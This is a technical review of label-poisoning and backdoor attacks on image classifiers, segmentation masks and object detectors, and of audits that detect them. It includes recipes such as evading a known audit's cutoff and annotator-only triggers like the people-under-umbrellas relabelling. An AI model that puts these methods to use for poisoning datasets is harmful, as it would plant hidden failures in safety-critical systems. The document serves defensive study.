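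*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that detectors improve when a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. It used 19 text and tabular datasets whose errors came from imperfect labelling rules. These errors are more realistic than random flips, but again nobody chose them to do harm. The experiments also relied on a correctly labelled validation set, which the owner of a suspect dataset may not have. In object detection, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that methods tested mainly on artificial errors struggled with real ones.

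*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies examples planted in the training data of models that process computer code. The attacker alters the code as well as the labels, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that change only the labels.

### When the model has fitted the false labels

An auditor usually calculates these scores from a model trained on the suspect dataset, and training pushes that model to reproduce false labels as well as true ones. If many dogs are labelled "cat", the network can reduce its loss by moving their features towards those of cats. The mislabelled dogs then have lower loss, their nearest neighbours are cats or other mislabelled dogs, and they lie close to the cat centre. As the model fits the false labels more completely, these scores make them look more normal.

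Dey and Islam measured this effect in a preprint from October 2026. They planted FLIP's 1,500 flips in CIFAR-10, then varied the source of the features while keeping the labels and the scoring method fixed. One source was a ResNet-32 trained on the corrupted labels. Another was DINOv2, a public image network trained on web images without labels. They froze DINOv2 so the suspect labels could not affect its features.

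On the dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance. It reached 0.967 with DINOv2's features.

To check whether a classifier's features were unsuitable for scoring labels, Dey and Islam trained the same ResNet-32 on correct labels and used its features to score the corrupted ones. The AUROC was 0.995, which shows that the problem was the false labels the original network had fitted. The experiment is a control rather than a defence, because an owner who had all the correct labels would have nothing to audit.

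AUPRC shows the same pattern. With 3% of labels flipped, random scoring would give about 0.03.

| Source of the features | Neighbour disagreement, truck to deer | Neighbour disagreement, dog to cat | Trimmed centre distance, truck to deer | Trimmed centre distance, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on corrupted labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
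| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Model trained on correct labels (control) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the dog-to-cat attack, the poisoned model's loss was slightly better than its features for identifying false labels, with an AUPRC of 0.10. The network had evidently not fully fitted every false label.

Frozen features from an independent model don't help every detection method. On the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 inside the "cat" class with the poisoned model's features, but 0.122 with DINOv2's. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within a class, and Dey and Islam argue that training on the poison creates that group. DINOv2 was not trained on the poison, so its features split the class nearly evenly, and the split had little to do with the flips. Independent features therefore suit scores that compare an image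 with its label, but not methods that search for hidden groups.

### How many good images an audit costs

An auditor who deletes suspect images also loses some with correct labels. Dey and Islam counted how many of the 48,500 correctly labelled images each method deleted to catch at least 90% of the flipped labels. Deleting at random would remove about 43,650 of them.

| Method | Good images lost, truck to deer | Good images lost, dog to cat |
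|---|---|---|
| Trimmed centre distance, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

SPECTRE and spectral signatures fell short on the dog-to-cat attack even after deleting half of every class. The truck-to-deer comparison is a little unfair to SPECTRE, because the cut that removed 8,555 good images also caught 96% of the flips, and a finer cut would have removed fewer good images. SPECTRE also performs worse when the class under attack is unknown. When Dey and Islam specified that class in the dog-to-cat case, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the flips and removed 1,739 good images, close to the centre-distance result, but a real auditor wouldn't know which class to specify.

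SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, so its results depend on whether the auditor ranks examples by class or across the whole dataset. On the dog-to-cat attack, deleting the 2,728 highest-scoring examples in the whole dataset removed 23% of the flipped labels, while deleting the same number of top-scoring examples from the "cat" class removed about 80%.

Reviewing the suspect images instead of deleting them reduces these drawbacks and keeps every correctly labelled image. To find 90% of the wrong labels, the centre-distance audit flagged 1,419 images on the truck-to-deer attack, of which 95% were wrongly labelled, and 3,432 on the dog-to-cat attack, of which 39% were. A reviewer could check either list far more quickly than all 50,000 images.

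The audit also takes little computing time. Running the smaller DINOv2 over the dataset took 278 seconds, compared with 3,372 seconds to train the ResNet-32 once. SPECTRE needs a model trained on the suspect labels before scoring, so auditing and then retraining takes about two full training runs, but only 1.08 with frozen features.

### Retraining on the images that remain

Catching flipped labels is useful only if it makes the model trained afterwards safer, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspect images, retrained the ResNet-32 from scratch and averaged the results of three runs. The neighbour rule flagged an image when more than half of its 20 neighbours had a different label. For the centre-distance audit, they deleted the same number of images as the neighbour rule had flagged.

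| Attack and audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no audit | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, centre distance | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no audit | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, centre distance | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

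On the truck-to-deer attack, the centre-distance audit removed the backdoor and restored most of the lost accuracy. A model trained on correct labels scored 92.6%. On the dog-to-cat attack, about a quarter of the triggered dogs were still classified as cats after the audit. A model trained on correct labels also makes this mistake on 6.1% of triggered dogs, so the flipped labels that the audit missed account for roughly 18 percentage points. That is far too much for a system that has to be secure.

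### Why a higher AUROC can leave a worse model

AUROC compares every bad label with every good one, but an auditor deletes or checks only the labels at the top of the list. Suppose there are 10 bad labels and 1,000 good ones, and the auditor can delete 20. Detector A ranks eight bad labels first and puts the other two behind 500 good labels. Detector B puts all ten behind 50 good labels. B has the higher AUROC, at 0.95 compared with 0.90 for A, but deleting the top 20 labels removes eight bad ones with A and none with B.

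Dey and Islam found the same effect on the dog-to-cat attack when they compared centre distance with confident learning, both using DINOv2 features. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC (0.959 compared with 0.951) but a much lower AUPRC (0.353 compared with 0.727). After each method had deleted 2,728 images, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with centre distance, so an owner who chose the method with the higher AUROC would have left the backdoor mostly intact.

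AUPRC is a better guide here, but an incomplete one. A variant of the neighbour score that weights neighbours by similarity had a higher AUPRC than the plain version on both attacks, but left attack success about three points higher each time. A difference that small could easily be chance, since results for the same method varied by two or three points between training runs. Such reversals are plausible, however, because flips can depend on one another, so two audits that catch the same number may weaken the backdoor by different amounts. Retraining on the filtered data is the most direct test, but it requires knowing the trigger. The owner of a suspect dataset usually doesn't know it and has to rely on published comparisons that include retraining.

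### An attacker who knows the audit

In these experiments the attacker made no effort to avoid detection. Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's encoder, scoring code and cutoff τ. The attacker calculated a suspicion score for each possible flip, discarded flips that scored above τ, and kept the most useful of the rest, as measured by FLIP. Each flip also changes the labels surrounding neighbouring examples, so the attacker repeated the selection three times.

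This strategy works well against the centre-distance score, which found only 1.4% of the evasive flips in the dog-to-cat attack. Neighbour disagreement found 58.5% of the same flips, although it did worse in the earlier tests. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the centre-distance audit but only five that passed the neighbour audit. Centre distance changes smoothly from image to image, so an attacker can find many flips just below its cutoff, but fewer just below the cutoff for a neighbour count.

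However, the attacks that avoided detection were much less successful. Dey and Islam retrained the model after each audit had removed 5% of the data. Attack success was between 14% and 16% when the attacker had evaded the neighbour audit, and between 22% and 24% when they had evaded the centre-distance audit. The audits had lowered these figures by only four or five points, which implies that the evasive attacks would have reached roughly 19% and 28% with no audit. The original attack reached 94.7%. On this pair of classes, an attacker facing the centre-distance audit had about the same success, 24%, whether or not they tried to evade it.

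The attacker in this experiment could choose which labels to flip but not which false label to give each image, and didn't design a new attack around the audit. A more thorough attacker might do better, so the result shouldn't reassure an owner too much.

Switching audits didn't help the defender either. When the attacker had prepared for the centre-distance audit, the neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the flips and the centre-distance audit caught 28.4%. Yet attack success after retraining differed by only about two points, which could be chance with only three runs. Dey and Islam conclude that, beyond some point, catching and deleting more flips no longer reduces the attack's success. Their evidence comes from one attack on one pair of classes.

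### Counting the flips that would look normal

Flipped labels are harder to detect when the two classes are similar. To measure this effect, Dey and Islam calculated the neighbour disagreement that each dog image in the training set would have if it were labelled "cat". For 265 of the 5,000 dog images, no more than half of the neighbours would have a different label, so an attacker could flip any one of these without triggering the rule. The same test on trucks labelled "deer" found no such images.

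When the attacker could flip only trucks with at least two of 20 neighbours labelled "deer", attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. Only eight trucks met even this very loose limit. To succeed, an attacker who relabels trucks as deer must therefore use flips that stand out from their neighbours.

| Attack | Flips that would look normal | Attack success without an audit | Attack success after the centre-distance audit |
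|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The count of normal-looking flips was zero for the attack that the audit stopped and above zero for the three it only weakened. Among those three, the count did not predict how much of the attack remained after retraining, since as much remained with 72 normal-looking flips as with 265. The evidence that the audit stops attacks with a count of zero is also limited. Of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them.

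The count also understates the attacker's options, because flipped labels that are close together make each other look normal. Calculating it requires correct labels, so an owner can't use it to screen a suspect dataset. It is more useful for deciding in advance which pairs of classes need extra human checks.

### Choosing a cutoff and an encoder

An auditor has to choose a cutoff for treating labels as suspicious, but can't use the 90% cutoff from the comparison, because finding it requires knowing which labels are false. The neighbour rule has a natural cutoff of one half, which caught 91.3% of the flipped labels in the truck-to-deer attack but only 67.7% in the dog-to-cat attack. Centre distance has no natural cutoff. Applying one half to its untrimmed version flagged 61 images in the truck-to-deer attack and three in the dog-to-cat attack.

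A trusted set of verified examples makes it easier to choose the cutoff. With 1,000 such examples, an auditor can set the cutoff to wrongly flag about 5% of correct labels. Untrimmed centre distance then caught 99.3% of truck-to-deer flips and 92.2% of dog-to-cat flips, flagging about 3,600 images each time. Dey and Islam's main tests assume that the owner has no trusted set, so their results may underestimate what an owner with one could achieve.

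The choice of encoder is a bigger uncertainty. DINOv2 separates CIFAR-10's classes so well that labelling each image by its nearest neighbours is right 96.3% of the time. The suspect labels can't affect its features, but it learned them from web images, which include cats, dogs and trucks like those in CIFAR-10. The features might be much less useful for medical scans, satellite pictures or factory inspections, none of which Dey and Islam tested.

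Their other results are similarly narrow, as they come from one dataset of small images in ten classes, one network architecture, one attack family, one working trigger and one poisoning rate, 3%. Other groups have also had little time to check the preprint. A clear explanation and a good control experiment support the advice to avoid features fitted to the suspect labels, so that advice probably applies more widely. The loss of good images, only 69 here, is much less likely to be as small in other settings.

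An owner with a trusted set can test an encoder before relying on it by checking whether verified examples of the same class lie close together in its feature space. If they don't, neighbour disagreement will flag many correct labels, and the owner needs an encoder trained on data more like their own.

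## Altered masks in semantic segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a label is a mask that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. An attacker can falsify a small part of a mask and leave the rest correct, which makes the damage harder to see in a model's overall score. An auditor also has to check millions of labels instead of one per image.

### What a mask contains and how training uses it

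A photograph in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, measures 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so its mask holds about 2.1 million labels. Annotators outline a car or a stretch of pavement and choose a class, and the software fills in the pixels. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) cites a German study that put the work at about an hour and a half per high-definition street image. One wrong choice of class can mislabel tens of thousands of pixels, and repeating the work to check it is expensive.

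The network gives every pixel a probability for each class, and training averages the cross-entropy penalty over all pixels. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the pixel's labelled class. Each pixel therefore acts much like a separate training example. Since all pixels count equally, a class that covers a third of the picture has far more influence on the loss than one that covers a hundredth.

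An attacker might relabel a whole class, for example by marking every pedestrian as road, or only certain objects, such as cyclists at night. Moving a boundary is subtler. If the masks consistently place the edge of the road half a metre onto the pavement, a model will learn to classify that strip as drivable.

The attacker can also leave an object out of the mask, and the effect depends on the label its pixels get instead. If the mask shows road where a pedestrian stands, the network learns a false label. If the pixels are marked "unlabelled", many training programs skip them, and the network has fewer pedestrians to learn from.

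### How averages hide the harm

The usual score for one class is its IoU, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the mask assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

Suppose pedestrians make up 1% of all pixels and road 33%, and an otherwise perfect model classifies 30% of pedestrian pixels as road. Pedestrian IoU is 0.7/1 = 0.70, and road IoU is 33/33.3 = 0.99. With 19 classes, the mean IoU only falls from 1 to about 0.98.

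| Measure | Perfect model | Model that reads 30% of pedestrian pixels as road |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |
| mIoU over 19 classes | 100% | 98.4% |
| Road IoU | 100% | 99.1% |
| Pedestrian IoU | 100% | 70.0% |

Even if the model missed every pedestrian, mIoU would fall by only 5.4 points. Each class has less effect on mIoU as the number of classes grows, so with about 150 classes, the error in the table would lower mIoU by 0.2 points.

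An owner should therefore check IoU for each class, using verified masks. This may not be enough for classes that matter to safety. If ten nearby pedestrians cover 10,000 pixels each and ten distant ones cover 500 each, a model that misses all the distant ones still has a pedestrian IoU of 95%. Counting the objects the model finds would show that it missed half.

### Random errors and consistent ones

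Careless outlines harm training less than biased ones. Suppose a third of annotators outline pedestrians exactly, a third draw the outline 2 pixels too far out, and a third draw it 2 pixels too far in. A third of the masks then include the pixels just outside the true edge, and two thirds include those just inside it. The most common label is correct on both sides of the edge, so a network can learn the true outline even though two thirds of the masks are wrong.

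If every annotator draws the outline of a 40 by 100 pixel rectangle 2 pixels too far out, the network learns a rectangle of 44 by 104 pixels, whose IoU with the true one is 0.87. A misleading annotation guideline would have the same effect as an attacker who moved every outline by 2 pixels.

Random mistakes in individual pixels also seem to do little harm to a model's average score. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) relabelled 50,000 random pixels, almost a tenth of the picture, in each image they poisoned. When they poisoned 5% of Cityscapes training images, mIoU on clean images was 73.3%, compared with 73.6% for an unattacked model. The test was mild because the random labels made up only about 0.5% of all training pixels.

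Missing objects are more harmful than mIoU suggests. Rottmann and Reese deleted people, vehicles, traffic lights and road signs from masks of simulated street scenes. The chance of deletion was 50% for objects of 500 pixels and fell steadily to zero at 10,000 pixels. Training on these masks instead of complete ones lowered one network's mIoU from 78.6% to 77.4%.

The same network did much worse at finding the objects themselves. It found 885 of the 1,151 objects that the researchers had deleted from the test masks when trained on complete masks, but only 632 when trained on masks with similar gaps. Although the deletions were random and left even the smallest eligible objects in half the masks, the network partly learned to overlook such objects.

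Medical images may be more sensitive to annotation errors. Rottmann and Reese cite work on CT scans in which models got worse as label noise increased.

### An attack that changes only the masks

Much of the research on attacking masks concerns backdoors, and most of these attacks also edit the images to insert a trigger. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues tested both attacks that edit the images and attacks that change only the masks. They used ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with about 150 classes, and relabelled the pixels of people as "palm" while leaving the rest of each mask correct.

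One version of the attack used a black line drawn on the images as the trigger. The other left the images unchanged and used an ordinary wall as the trigger. In every training image that showed both a wall and a person, the person was labeled as a palm in the mask. The second version is a label-only attack, similar to the earlier one that used combinations of objects against multi-label models.

Both versions poisoned nearly 20% of the training images. On new images containing a wall, three different networks labelled between 72% and 76% of person pixels as palm. With the black line, the share was 78% to 83%. A cruder label-only version, which labelled every pixel of the poisoned masks as wall, succeeded on 51% to 72% of pixels but lowered clean mIoU by more than 3 points.

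Relabelling only the people lowered clean mIoU by at most 0.6 points, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the attack is stealthy. But with 150 classes, losing one class completely can't lower mIoU by more than about 0.7 points. They don't report IoU for people alone, and an owner who tested that class on verified indoor scenes would probably notice the attack at once.

The experiment used one dataset, one pair of classes, a high poisoning rate and networks that are now old, so it provides only limited evidence about label-only attacks on masks. It also didn't test whether an attack like FLIP, whose trigger never appears in the training images, would work on masks.

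### Attacks that change images and masks

The Influencer attack pastes a small picture of Hello Kitty into street scenes as a trigger and relabels the cars as road. The trigger doesn't have to touch a car, because a segmentation network also uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it. The basic version reached a success rate of about 95% when Lan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the Cityscapes training images. They also printed the trigger on a large sheet and filmed it outdoors, where the attack succeeded on 60% to 64% of car pixels.

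Lan and colleagues' random relabelling barely affected clean accuracy but made the backdoor much stronger. With 5% of images poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 62% to 92%, and poisoning about 7% of the Cityscapes images was enough to reach 95%. Noise that barely changes mIoU can therefore still help an attacker. The random labels came from other classes in the same image, so Lan and colleagues argue that predicting them forced the network to pay more attention to the whole scene, including a distant trigger.

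Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, blended a trigger into satellite images and replaced every class in the masks with the next one on the list. The trigger is hard to see, but a reviewer can easily catch the altered masks because almost any pixel they check will be wrong.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks, all of which alter the images as well as the masks. Some make the model label cars as people or road, some make it see cars on an empty road, and some make it label pavement as road. Others affect only a car that carries the trigger, or only red cars that carry it.

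The attacker first trains a substitute model on similar data and calculates each class's centre, as in the centre-distance score but averaging over pixels instead of whole images, then measures the distance between each pair of centres. A short distance means the network already represents the two classes similarly, so it should take less poisoning to confuse them. Cars and road were the second-closest pair, which partly explains the choice of that attack. Different substitute models ranked the pairs in much the same order, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

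The results only partly support choosing classes this way. When Zhang and colleagues turned cars into eleven background classes, the success rate was above 90% for every class, even distant ones such as sky. When they turned different objects into road, the success rate ranged from 94% for cars to 1% for trains. They note that trains are rare in the data, so the number of examples may explain this range better than distance does.

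In the main experiments, on the driving dataset BDD100K, the four attacks on whole classes had success rates of 91% to 98%. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the rates were still 88% to 93%. The main network, ConvNeXt-T, lost at most 0.6 points of mIoU on clean images, which fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the effect on clean accuracy as minimal. But PSPNet, an older network, lost 8 to 10 points in three of the four attacks, which an owner with verified test masks would notice.

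They also tested six defences:

- Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images equal to 10% of the dataset reduced success to between 49% and 58%.
- Pruning, which removes little-used parts of the network, had almost no effect.
- Separating suspicious images by their training loss and then retraining left success between 78% and 91%.
- Three methods for spotting images that contain a trigger mostly did little better than guessing, and none had an AUROC above 0.66.

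Only the loss-based defence compares the suspect masks with a model's predictions. The losses for clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily. Zhang and colleagues attribute this overlap to the attack changing only part of each mask.

### From pixel scores to image scores

Methods for finding accidental annotation errors examine parts of a mask. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (Lad and Mueller, 2023) scores each pixel by the probability that a model not trained on that image gives to the pixel's labelled class. It then combines the pixel scores into one score per image, so that a reviewer can start with the worst-scoring images.

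The simplest way to combine the pixel scores is to take their mean, but this hides errors that affect few pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. The 9,900 correctly labelled ones score 0.95, and the 100 pixels of a pedestrian labelled "road" score 0.05. The mean is 0.941, barely below the 0.95 of an image with no errors. A hazy but correctly labelled image in which every pixel scores 0.93 would have a lower mean.

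Lad and Mueller propose the softmin, a weighted average in which a pixel with score *s* has the weight

exp((1 − *s*)/0.1)

Each pedestrian pixel then has about 8,100 times the weight of a correctly labelled one, and the image's score falls to 0.06, while the hazy image's score stays at 0.93.

They tested the scores on SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes whose true masks are known. The table gives AUPRC for one of their two networks. Random ranking would score about 0.2 for missing classes and distorted outlines, and 0.3 for swaps.

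| Image score | Class missing from the mask | Two classes swapped | Outline distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of pixel scores | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Softmin | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Average over connected regions | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| IoU of prediction and mask | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Swapped classes were easy to find, probably because exchanging two classes throughout an image often changes a large area. Distorted outlines were much harder to find. Model confidence is naturally lower near edges, which also lowers the softmin of correctly labelled images. In the example above, 200 correctly labelled edge pixels with a score of 0.3 would be enough to lower a clean image's score to 0.34.

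### Comparing predicted and annotated regions

Rottmann and Reese avoid the problem with edges by judging whole regions. Their method has three steps:

1. A network predicts a mask for an image it hasn't trained on, and the method groups neighbouring pixels of the same predicted class into regions.
2. It picks out regions, such as a predicted pedestrian, where the annotated mask has no pixel of that class.
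3. A second model estimates the chance that the prediction is right, based on the region's size, its shape and the network's uncertainty. If the chance is high, a person checks the annotation.

In the hardest Cityscapes test, the masks lacked 746 objects. With a network trained on the original masks, the method flagged 780 regions and found 453 of the missing objects, or 61%. Without the third step, reviewers would have found 540 but would have had to check all 2,646 regions of disagreement.

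The method also found real errors. The researchers reviewed the 200 most suspicious regions in each dataset and, counting only clear cases, confirmed 115 errors in the Cityscapes training data, 95 in PASCAL VOC and 134 in COCO-Stuff. The last two are collections of everyday photographs.

The method is designed to find objects that the mask omits or misclassifies. It can't find slightly shifted outlines, because the predicted and annotated regions still overlap. It is also poorly suited to invented objects, such as a car drawn on an empty road. The network would correctly predict road there, but if that prediction connects to the predicted road around it, the combined region overlaps the annotated road and the method discards it. Lad and Mueller's pixel scores should catch this case, since a good model would assign "car" a low probability on an empty road.

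### Would these methods catch consistent relabelling?

Neither paper tests an attacker who always makes the same change. Lad and Mueller chose the swapped classes at random for each image, and Rottmann and Reese decided independently for each object whether to delete it. Their networks could therefore learn the right answer from other images.

If an attacker relabels a share *q* of all pedestrians as road, a network that fits those labels will give a typical pedestrian pixel a probability of about *q* for road and 1 − *q* for pedestrian. The false masks stand out clearly when *q* is 5%, but at 60% the correct masks look more suspicious than the false ones. At 100%, the network never predicts a pedestrian, so neither method has anything to flag. Leaving each image out of training offers little protection, as with confident learning.

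A conditional attack can falsify the mask of every training image that meets its condition and still leave most pedestrians correctly labelled. In the wall attack, every training image with a wall and a person had a false mask, and the networks repeated the false label on about three quarters of person pixels in new images. A model trained for an audit would presumably predict the false label about as often. The remaining quarter of those pixels might still give an image a low softmin, so the audit could catch some of the false masks.

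Rottmann and Reese's method found fewer missing objects when the checking model had learned from the kind of errors it was supposed to find. On Cityscapes, it found 61% of the missing objects after training on the original masks but only 46% after training on masks with similar gaps. In the simulated scenes, the share fell from 76% to 55%. A consistent attack would probably cause a larger drop.

As with single labels, the best remedy is to check the annotations with a model that was not trained on them. An auditor could train one on verified masks or on another dataset with the same classes, then count its disagreements with the annotations for each pair of classes, as confident learning does for whole images. Forty people annotated as palms would stand out in this count, even if none of the 40 images looked especially suspicious. Separate counts for each annotator and type of scene would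 help expose conditional attacks.

### Using a general segmentation model as a second opinion

General-purpose segmentation models may also provide independent predictions. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user points to. It was trained on a very large collection of other images, so false masks in the owner's dataset can't affect it unless someone trains it further on that dataset.

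SAM predicts outlines without classes, so it can help check a mask's shape but not its label. If an attacker relabels a pedestrian as road, SAM may outline a figure where the annotated mask shows uninterrupted road. But if the attacker relabels a person as a palm, the two outlines match, and detecting the change requires a second model to classify what is inside each outline. SAM may also outline shadows and road markings, which would cause false alarms.

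An attacker can also target the checking model itself. Zhang and colleagues used photographs of laboratory vessels to plant backdoors in a small version of SAM 2, that model's successor. The trigger made masks change shape, disappear or appear where there was no object, and each type of attack succeeded about 91% of the time. An auditor should therefore get the model from its original developer and avoid versions fine-tuned by others.

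## Altered boxes and classes in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. The label for each training image is a list of boxes, each with a class and the coordinates of two opposite corners. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs used in most of this research, has about 118,000 training images and 80 classes. An attacker who controls the annotations can give a box the wrong class, move or resize it, delete it, or add a box where there is no object.

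### What each change teaches the detector

Training compares the detector's predicted boxes with the annotated ones. A class loss penalises wrong classes, and a position loss penalises misplaced box edges. Changing an annotated box's class therefore works like flipping an image's label, while moving the box trains the detector to predict boxes in the wrong place.

Deleted and invented boxes affect a further judgement, which is whether a region contains an object at all. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, describe how YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, learns this. For each candidate box, the network gives a confidence *C*, and training adds a penalty proportional to

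(*C* − target)²

The target confidence is the IoU of the candidate box and the annotated box if the candidate matches an annotated object, and 0 if there is no annotated object there. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9, and its box has an IoU of 0.9 with the annotated one, so the penalty is 0. If an attacker deletes the annotated box, the same correct prediction has a penalty of 0.81 before weighting, and training lowers the network's confidence in it.

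Deleting a pedestrian's box teaches the detector that the pedestrian is background, because a list of boxes, unlike a segmentation mask, usually has no way to mark a region as unlabelled. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector that is still common, has the same weakness. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain objects, and the detector makes no prediction outside those regions.

### How far a box can move

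Suppose an attacker shifts a 100 by 100 pixel box 20 pixels to the right. The old and new boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. The shifted box passes a test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 but fails one that requires 0.75. The 0.5 threshold allows a sideways shift of up to 33 pixels, and the 0.75 threshold allows 14. These limits are tighter for smaller objects, since a 20-pixel shift lowers the IoU of a 40 by 40 box to 0.33.

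The usual score for detectors, mAP, depends on the threshold. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with an annotated box meets the threshold. Average precision summarises how well the detector ranks correct boxes above false ones for a single class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Some researchers use only the 0.5 threshold, while others average the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

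If every training box is shifted by a fifth of its width, a detector might find every object but shift its own boxes in the same way. On correctly annotated test images, its boxes would have an IoU of 0.67 with the true ones. It would score 100% at the 0.5 threshold but 40% averaged over the ten thresholds, because 0.67 passes only four of them. An owner who needs accurate box positions should therefore check the averaged score as well.

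### Early attacks that also edited the images

The first backdoor attacks on detectors combined false boxes with a trigger pasted into the images. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class. The table gives its results on COCO, with mAP measured at the 0.5 threshold on images without the trigger.

| Effect of the trigger | Images poisoned | Attack success, Faster R-CNN | Attack success, YOLOv3 | Clean mAP, Faster R-CNN | Clean mAP, YOLOv3 |
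|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person appears where there is none | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 38.6% | 54.1% |
| The object carrying the trigger becomes a person | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% | 36.1% | 53.4% |
| Every object in the image becomes a person | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 52.4% |
| A person carrying the trigger disappears | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 36.9% | 53.9% |

Making the detector report a nonexistent object was easiest, probably because it only had to learn to recognise the trigger. Hiding a person required it to learn that the trigger overrides everything else in the box. The disappearance attack also needed many examples. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, a much rarer class, they could poison only 1% of the images in a smaller dataset, and the attack succeeded 37% of the time.

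Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, hid objects of any class from the detector. They pasted a white patch onto randomly chosen objects and set the width and height of their boxes to zero, effectively deleting them. With 5% of COCO poisoned, Faster R-CNN's mAP on images with the patch was 10.6%, compared with 35.2% for a detector trained on correct boxes. On clean images, its mAP fell only from 37.4% to 36.9%.

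Results from this method vary widely between detectors. When *BadDet+* (2026) retested it on COCO, objects disappeared 29% of the time with FCOS, 44% with Faster R-CNN and 98% with DINO, a newer design.

Recent work has focused on making triggers practical outdoors. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that a detector trained with a trigger in one corner of the image hardly responded to it elsewhere. Attack success averaged only about 4% over 144 positions across the image. Their attack pastes in photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, at many sizes and positions. It covers six goals, including false, missing and misclassified objects, and they report that it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. The attacker has to edit the training images as well as the annotations, so an annotator with access only to the labels couldn't carry it out.

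### People under umbrellas

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, removed the need to edit images. In their scenario, a developer hires outsiders only to annotate, and one of them changes the labels. The trigger is already in the photographs, as in the multi-label attack that used combinations of objects, but it also depends on the objects' positions. Their main example is a person holding an umbrella overhead.

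The annotations themselves show which images to poison. A program looks for a "person" box and an "umbrella" box that meet two conditions:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.
- Both sides of the person's box lie within the umbrella's width.

This selected 3,645 pairs in 1,779 COCO images, or 1.5% of the training set. In one version of the attack, the annotator changes the person's class to "stop sign". In the other, they delete the person's box.

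Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on these labels, then filmed people with umbrellas in varying light and from different angles and distances. Both versions of the attack succeeded in about 99% of frames on average, or 95% to 98% when the umbrella's position varied more. The mAP on clean images at the 0.5 threshold fell by at most 0.9 points. The attack became less reliable when fewer than 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, so a rare arrangement of objects might not work.

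This is the strongest evidence here that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor in a detector, but it is narrow because the 17,100 test frames come from only nine videos with a few people and umbrellas. The backdoor also activated in some frames where the umbrella was in the wrong position, up to 4% of them on average and 11% in one video.

Relabelling people as stop signs is much easier to detect than deleting their boxes, which leaves no false label to find. Stop signs are uncommon in COCO, so thousands of people labelled "stop sign" would probably make up a large share of that class, and an auditor who looked at a few of its boxes would notice.

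Zhao and colleagues tested three defences that examine the trained model or the images it receives. None inspects the training annotations, the only thing this attacker changes. One of the three, Chan and colleagues' Detector Cleanse, blends pieces of other objects into each detected box and checks whether the predictions vary as much as they should. It flagged five of 30 attacked samples when the attack changed the person to a stop sign, and one of 30 when the attack made the person disappear.

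### Mis-drawn lanes

Attackers can also falsify positions in lane detection, where the labels are lines of points that mark the edges of each lane. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious annotation vendor who redraws these lines to point the wrong way whenever two traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, are beside the lane.

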